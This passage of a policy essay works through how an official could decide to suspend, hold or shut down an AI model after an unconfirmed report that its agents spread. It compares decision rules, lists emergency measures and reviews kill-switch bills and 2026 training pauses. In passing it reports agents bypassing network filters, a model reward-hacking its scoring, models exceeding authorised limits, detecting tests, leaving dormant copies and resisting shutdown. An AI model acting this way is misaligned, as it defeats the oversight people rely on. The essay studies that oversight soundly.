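When the estimate is poor, the official can use break-even analysis, which requires judging only whether the probability that the report is true exceeds a threshold. In version B the threshold is 0.1%, so advisers who put the probability at 1% and 20% can agree to suspend without settling their differences. The official then has to decide only whether the adviser who said 0.01% has good grounds for that estimate.

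A record of false alarms would not be enough. Suppose 50 similar reports had all turned out to be false. If each report really had a 1% chance of being true, ten times the threshold, there would still be a 61% chance that all 50 would be false.

The official can also fix the probability and solve for the loss at which a suspension breaks even. At a probability of 1%, that loss is $1 trillion, which lies between versions A and B. With the fat-tailed distribution described earlier, the average loss reaches $1 trillion if the ceiling is about $250 trillion, or roughly two years of world output. Whether AI agents could do that much damage may be easier to discuss than an abstract probability.

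Break-even analysis fails when the threshold falls in the middle of the credible range, because it then shows only why people disagree. It also requires an estimate of what share of the loss the measure would prevent. Few people can reliably tell a danger of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so someone who answers "surely more likely than that" may be reacting to how frightening the report sounds.

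### Maximin and minimax regret

Some decision rules use no probabilities. With maximin, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. In version B, the worst outcome is a loss of $5,005 billion if the official suspends the model, including the cost of the suspension, and $10,000 billion if the model keeps running, so maximin favours suspension.

This approach appeals because nobody has to defend a probability estimate, which matters most when the worst outcome would be intolerable and avoiding it would require only modest sacrifices. Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, usually a critic of precaution, who accepts "a large margin of safety" when people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability.

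But an official who followed maximin would in effect be treating the report as certainly true, and would order a suspension whenever a confirmed threat would justify one. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that has passed its trials and would probably save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would harm millions. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug.

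He also thinks the rule often gives no answer. No policy rules out a pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case. And both developing AI and forgoing it may lead to disaster, since AI might destroy humanity or might cure the worst diseases.

Minimax regret is a more moderate rule. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances, and the decision-maker picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The right choice carries no regret, so the official compares only how bad each possible mistake would be.

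| Mistake | Regret in version A | Regret in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending when the report is false | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Leaving the model running when the report is true | $20 billion | $4,995 billion |

The official who follows this rule suspends the model in version B even if the probability is one in a billion. The same happens in version A, where suspending at a probability of 1% was a clear overreaction. With only two options and a report that is either true or false, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming a 50% probability. So any report that describes a loss of more than $20 billion would be enough to take the model offline, even one written by a competitor.

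An opponent of the suspension could use the rule just as easily, by claiming that taking the model away might cause a $20 trillion disaster. Suspending would then carry the larger possible regret, and the official would have to leave the model running. Without probabilities, the official cannot favor the more believable claim.

Minimax regret does better when the official has more options. The three-day hold costs $1.07 billion. If the test is accurate and the delay does no extra damage, that is its maximum regret, because the official will make the right choice after the test. The hold therefore beats both a full suspension and leaving the model running. But an official who follows the rule would still have to order a hold after every frightening report.

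### Measures that do acceptably under many models

The official can try several probabilities instead of discarding them, and look for an option that never does badly. The table gives the average cost of each option under four sets of assumptions, using the figures from the running example and assuming a reliable test.

| Assumptions | Leave running | Suspend for 14 days | Hold for 3 days and test |
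|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, probability 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Version A, probability 10% | $5.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Version B, probability 0.01% | $1.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Version B, probability 1% | $100 billion | $55 billion | $51 billion |

In every row, the hold is at most about $1.1 billion worse than the best option. In the last row, leaving the model running costs $49 billion more than the hold. An official could choose the hold without deciding which row is right, and two advisers could support it for different reasons.

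Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Funding defences against cyberattacks is a good example because the defences would also be useful against human criminals.

Deciding which assumptions to include is difficult. If the official dropped the last row, leaving the model running would rank slightly above the hold, because it would never be more than about $0.9 billion worse than the best option. The choice therefore depends on the row the advisers disagree about, and leaving that row out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

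For some questions, no option is acceptable under every model of how AI will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that openly available AI could make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it is not. Restricting access might contain a dangerous system but would concentrate power in a few companies. Anyone choosing between these policies has to judge which danger is more likely.

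### Numbers with a written case

In a proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Phillips-Robins keeps the cost-benefit test but doesn't make it the only basis for a decision. He proposed amending Circular A-4, the US government's guide to analysing regulations. Agencies would estimate the costs and benefits of measures against catastrophic risks as well as they could, include the fat tails, and state how uncertain the estimates were. If the case for a measure relied on a very small chance of an enormous loss, they would also have to explain in words why the measure made sense.

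The explanation is meant to guard against what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Ignoring small probabilities is not a satisfactory answer. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one, and they would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more. If they accept every further trade, they end up preferring a minute chance of saving a vast number, and to avoid that they have to refuse a trade that looks just like the ones they accepted.

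Phillips-Robins thinks the problem is smaller in practice because extraordinary claims deserve extra doubt. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be true, but if the claim is that it will save billions, the most likely explanation is often a mistake in the analysis. On some models, a claim should count for less as the claimed benefit grows, because the probability that the claim is true falls faster than the benefit rises.

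Weitzman gave vaguer estimates more weight, but he was writing about a different kind of doubt than Phillips-Robins. Weitzman's doubt is about how bad a real hazard could become, so it should make the official more cautious about agents that really are spreading. Phillips-Robins's doubt is about whether a claim is sound at all. If the report comes from an anonymous source with no server logs, a claimed loss of $10 trillion makes it less believable, and the official should lower the probability.

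A written case also has weaknesses. Officials may have only hours to write it, they can decide first and find reasons afterwards, and a vivid story may persuade people more than it should. Circular A-4 covers only formal rulemaking, so the amendment would not apply to an emergency suspension, although Phillips-Robins proposed separate non-binding principles for other decisions.

Some of the work can be done in advance. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that people can't list the disasters advanced AI might cause, let alone give each one a probability. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government described an imaginary bomb that scattered radioactive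 caesium in Atlanta, specified the street corner and wind speed, and asked insurers what they would have to pay out.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that this can't remove the uncertainty, and the underwriters would have no past AI catastrophes to check their prices against. But detail can show that a frightening idea has no plausible mechanism, and it can also reveal dangers nobody had considered.

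In version B, a written case would have to cover how copied agents could cause $10 trillion of damage, which services would fail, why nobody could restore them, and how many of the agents still depend on the developer's servers. If nobody can explain a loss above $1 trillion, the official should redo the calculation with $1 trillion, which raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1%.

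## Choosing a measure that can be withdrawn, and judging it afterwards

The official now has a written case and a range of probabilities that informed people could defend. Suspending the model for 14 days is only one option. Some others are far less disruptive, and some are much harder to undo. When the probability is doubtful, it makes sense to start with the least disruptive measure that would prevent a useful share of the loss, then withdraw it if the report proves false or go further if it proves true.

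A cheap measure can be worth taking on weak evidence even if it prevents much less of the loss than an expensive one. Suppose the developer could cut off the model's internet access for $50 million, a hundredth of the cost of the suspension, and that this would prevent 5% of the loss in version B, compared with 50% for the suspension. The threshold would be 0.05 / (0.05 × 10,000), or 0.01%. Compared with doing nothing, the official could justify cutting internet access at a probability of 0.01%, the three-day hold at about 0.02% and the full suspension only at 0.1%.

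### Seven measures, from cheapest to most lasting

Few laws or company policies say what should trigger each measure or end it, so the entries below are suggestions.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | What ends it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | An odd pattern in the logs or an unconfirmed report | The developer's security team | Engineers find an innocent explanation | Nobody acts on the alerts, or the model hides its actions |
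| Cutting tools or network access | Agents reach systems they have no permission to use | The developer, or the customer running the agents | Engineers close the route | The agents find another route |
| Holding one training run | That model shows a dangerous ability or habit | The developer | The model passes a test named in advance | Earlier models keep running |
| Pausing a class of training | Several models show the same fault | One developer, or several together | A fix works for the whole class | Competitors carry on |
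| Withdrawing a model | Credible evidence that its use could do serious harm | The developer or a regulator | New safeguards pass an independent test | Copies run elsewhere, or users lose a vital service |
| Ordering a shutdown | Investigators confirm a loss of control | A government | Investigators show that the threat has gone | The order comes too late or takes down essential services |
| A lasting ban | Strong evidence that no safeguard is good enough | Legislatures, perhaps under a treaty | Repeal | Development moves into secret, or nobody can agree when to repeal |

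A withdrawal takes the model away from customers. A shutdown stops it everywhere, including inside the developer's own offices.

The order is rough, since holding a large training run may cost the developer more than withdrawing a minor model for a week. But no hospital depends on a model that is still being trained, and engineers can usually restart training from a saved copy. Pausing the training of a successor would not help the official, who is dealing with a model already in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments need to control its use, and restrictions on training matter less.

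Even a shutdown is harder than it sounds. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Control of these is usually divided among several companies, and stopping the agent at one place can leave it active at another. If the model's servers stop responding, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. No action at any of the six places recalls a payment or message already sent.

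Developers are trying to get around this with layers of defences. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown would help against a hazard that doubles every day, but it would also remove the person who might notice that a grid operator depends on the model.

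In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic stops mainly for accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow. These stops should be quick to reset, like the circuit-breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately resists control, he recommends escalating in authorised steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down whole networks and, at the extreme, power grids. Shutting down power grids could kill people on life support, so he also wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and electricity beforehand. In terms of the threshold rule, this preparation reduces the harm done by acting.

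A halted system can also be dangerous if nobody secures it. Perez recounts how an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A developer that uses one model to monitor AI agents could make a similar mistake by shutting down the monitor and leaving the agents running.

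### How often nobody could stop the system

Perez also tried to measure how often people manage to stop harmful AI. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had language models from two competing companies classify each one independently. He resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He then excluded the incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

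| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped it, but nobody did | 340 |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use or require it | 506 |
| The technical means did not exist | 126 |

80% of the incidents ended without a stop, but only 52% had no usable means of stopping. He never judged a stop impossible even in principle. Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for 32 of the 241 stops, and most of the others came from companies, regulators and courts.

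Among the 35 incidents in which an agentic system lacked a usable stop, the technology to stop it was missing in 30 and the authority to do so in 5. But most of those 30 systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so these incidents provide little evidence about self-copying programs. Just two incidents in the whole set involved a system that resisted being stopped.

The headline figure probably overstates the problem. A database of harms is likely to miss cases in which someone quietly stopped a system in time, and Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. The split between legal and technical gaps depends partly on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The two language models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. The study is still a good reason to check, before an emergency,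 that someone has both the authority and the means to stop a system. If nobody has both, e is zero and no probability is high enough to justify the order.

People also fail to use a stop that works. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. After a campaign reminded riders about the buttons, the same escalator trapped someone else in July, and it stopped within about two minutes. Two cases prove little, but a reminder costs almost nothing, and a developer can rehearse a shutdown for as little.

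### Deciding in advance what ends the measure

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good model for lifting an emergency measure. In March 2019 the US regulator grounded the plane within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The order had no end date, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it flew again. It did not require the accident investigation to finish first, a condition that might have kept safe planes on the ground.

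The moratorium on deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout was set to last six months. A court blocked it, criticising the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost. A pause on a whole class of AI training could be too broad in the same way if it covered models without the fault that prompted it.

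A fixed date can also come too early. Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift containment before they have removed the threat, they face the same threat again, and that a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other machines.

The official can allow for both dangers by making the default depend on what the engineers find. If they have found no copies by day 14, the suspension should lapse unless the official renews it with written reasons. If they have confirmed that copies exist, it should continue for as long as it helps to contain them.

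*What happens after we stop AI* argues, as some campaigners do, that people can try to stop before they know how they would decide to resume. That is reasonable in the first hours of an emergency, but much less so for a measure that may last for years, because Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent by default.

The case for a lasting halt relies on our being unable to see where AI development becomes dangerous. A talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where it is safest to brake early. This is a serious argument if the cliff is there. But a driver loses only a few minutes by braking, while a ban that lasted decades could lead to the deaths of people AI might have saved. Not knowing where the danger begins also makes it hard to know when to lift the ban. US Senator Bernie Sanders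 wants to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of the Senate's AI bills to advance.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily adopted several measures from the middle of the ranking. Most of these applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. The practice tasks and the software around them are called environments.

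| Measure | Reported terms | Position on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | A longer hold | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (disclosed 31 August) | Several weeks | Apparently over |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (by 25 September) | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards | Apparently still in force |
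| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | No new date reported | Apparently still shelved |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A two-week pause is easy to check, but completing it doesn't show that the models are any safer. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This suggests that the August measures had not fixed the problem, although OpenAI may also have become better at noticing such behaviour.

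The September pause had a more sensible exit condition, because it depended on safeguards instead of the calendar. It also covered tool use, which went further than pausing training alone. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough to end the pause. The trigger is also unclear to outsiders, since the Press Trust of India linked the pause to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

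Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No customer depended on it yet, and OpenAI can still release it later. The company presumably loses revenue, but users still have the existing models.

Outsiders can't judge a measure they don't know about. Perez notes that Anthropic's August post disclosed two delays that the company had not announced at the time. In February, Anthropic undid part of a model's training after finding that the model earned rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. Both may have been good decisions, but nobody outside the company could learn from them for months.

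### Amodei's proposal to slow development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

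A common objection to pausing is that a company loses part of its lead if it pauses alone. Coordination would address this, because the company would keep its lead if every competitor paused too. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, which a company can accept without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and wants American companies to stay ahead of China. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". His point about China has some force even for people who fear AI, because a slowdown that leaves out a capable and less careful competitor may only change who builds dangerous AI first. But that point does not show that an agreement including China would fail.

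Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model, as ETV Bharat reported in September. Leaving such delays to each company works if it can recognise its own dangerous models and will accept losing sales. The year's incidents suggest that companies recognise at least some dangerous models late. People who want an immediate halt object that checkpoints help only if evaluators can see the danger before a model reaches the threshold, and models are getting better at detecting tests.

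Coordinated pacing also has practical difficulties. In its August post, Anthropic asked for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for it. Companies that agree to slow their own progress may break competition law, and each will want proof that the others are keeping to the deal. A sceptic may add that such an agreement would favour the companies already ahead. Perez argues that even a slower industry would need someone with the power to stop a system already running. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers controls and audits but not halting a system.

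I think the evaluators are the most useful part of the proposal for someone in the official's position.

 They cost little, a company can withdraw them, and people already inside could tell the official within hours whether a report was credible.

### Who could order a shutdown

Only seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined contain a binding requirement to stop anything. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to press it. Vietnam's law is the most complete, since its agencies can require that a system be suspended after a serious incident. The United States has no equivalent, though three initiatives from the summer and autumn of 2026 would begin to create one.

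| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's order of 18 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government finds that a serious incident has occurred outside testing | Apparently the company's own judgement | None yet |
| Authority | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Officials can only recommend new laws |
| Expiry of a shutdown | None in the bill | Apparently up to the company | Not yet decided |
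| Review | A petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court | No outside review reported | Independent checks that the switch works are under study |
| Status in early October 2026 | In a House subcommittee | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September | Recommendations due on 16 November |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It would require them to be able to stop the system, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The secretary could order these steps after an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

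The official's main difficulty is that the trigger requires an incident to have already occurred. A report with a 1% chance of being true would not meet that condition, although 1% is ten times the threshold in version B. The strict trigger does prevent many false alarms. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a short hold on credible evidence and keep the full shutdown for confirmed incidents.

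In another respect the trigger is very loose. The bill also counts a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include fairly trivial faults. The bill excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) and "other structured testing", but lawyers could argue over whether this covers the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and then went beyond it.

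A company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a ruling would probably come too late to affect a 14-day suspension. With no expiry date, an order could continue simply because nobody had reconsidered it. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights and activity data, which would help anyone judging the order later.

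Ted Lieu introduced the bill in July and wants Congress to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By early October it had one cosponsor. In a press release from his office, one supporter argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If so, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch even without the law, though perhaps not to let a government use it.

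Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave the company in charge of it. The company knows its system best and can act fastest, but it also loses the most money by acting. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul's objection was enough to block it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that an open-ended rule would reach search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Paul's objection is a good reason to define the covered systems narrowly, as Lieu's bill tries to do, but it doesn't justify leaving the largest ones without a switch.

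California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. His order of 18 September 2026 reopens the question. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* makes clear that the order does not require a kill switch now. One idea under study is for an independent organisation to keep checking that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Neither bill in Congress has attracted much attention for this kind of testing, but an untested switch may fail when it is needed. The state announced its experts on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

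### Judging a suspension that proved unnecessary

Suppose the official suspends the model, the engineers find no copies, and the public learns that the government spent $5 billion on a false alarm. That outcome is very weak evidence of whether the decision was sound.

At the 0.1% threshold, a thousand suspensions cost $5 trillion and prevent $5 trillion of damage, although about 999 of them are false alarms. At a probability of 1%, ten of the thousand reports would be true, and the suspensions would prevent $50 trillion of damage at the same cost, even though 99% of them would still look like mistakes.

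No one would see this balance within a single career, either. If each suspension has a 0.1% chance of being warranted, there is an even chance that the first 693 would all be false alarms. At one suspension a month, that would take almost 58 years, and the model would be offline nearly half the time. Nobody would tolerate this policy for long, which is another argument for the cheaper measures. Starting each time with the three-day hold and a reliable test would cut the cost of a thousand reports from $5 trillion to about $1.1 trillion and prevent the same loss.

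People find it hard to judge decisions this way. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. In some descriptions the man recovered, and in others he died. The students rated the decision more highly when he lived, although the surgeon had known the same things in either case. When asked, they generally agreed that the outcome should not count.

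In the gambles, participants also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. This bias counts against the official after a false alarm, because everyone can see that the rejected option, leaving the model running, would have been fine. The same bias makes an official who ignores a 1% chance of catastrophe look good, since 99 times in 100 nothing happens.

Reviewers can learn from outcomes when there are enough of them. Suppose the official had given each report a 10% chance of being true. If those estimates were accurate, the chance of 50 false alarms in a row would be only about 0.5%. After such a run, reviewers would have good reason to distrust the official's estimates, though not to condemn any single suspension on that ground alone.

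False alarms may also make later warnings less effective. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared places by false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. After allowing for other factors, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places). The likely reason is that people who have sat through many false alarms stop taking shelter.

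Later evidence is less clear. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action, and that residents had little idea what the ratio was. The earlier result still deserves weight because Simmons and Sutter counted deaths rather than relying on what people say they do.

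The comparison with AI is loose because nobody can ignore a suspension of the model they use. The more likely damage is that companies would report problems late, courts would block orders or legislators would remove the power to issue them. If a suspension then prevented 40% of the loss instead of 50%, the threshold in version B would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%. That increase matters, but it is far too small to make every false alarm an overreaction.

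Reviewers also need to check whether the alarm was really false. If a suspension stops the agents before they spread, the public sees two uneventful weeks, just as it would if there had been no agents. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart only by examining the logs and the preserved model.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can separate a reasonable false alarm from an overreaction by asking:

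- What did the official know at the time, and was the probability above the threshold on that evidence? A reviewer should answer this before reading what the engineers found, if possible.
- How would the suspension have reduced the loss if the report had been true? The Fable 5 suspension looks weak on this point, because other models could apparently do the same things.
- Did the official count the harm to users and check which essential services relied on the model?
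- Was there a cheaper measure that would have done nearly as well, such as cutting network access or holding the model for three days while engineers tested the report?
- Did the official say in advance what would end the suspension, and lift it when that happened? A justified suspension can turn into an overreaction on day 15.
- Would the official have made the same decision about a report from a different source, or about a different company's model?
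- After the alarm proved false, did anyone use what they had learned to improve the estimate for the next report?
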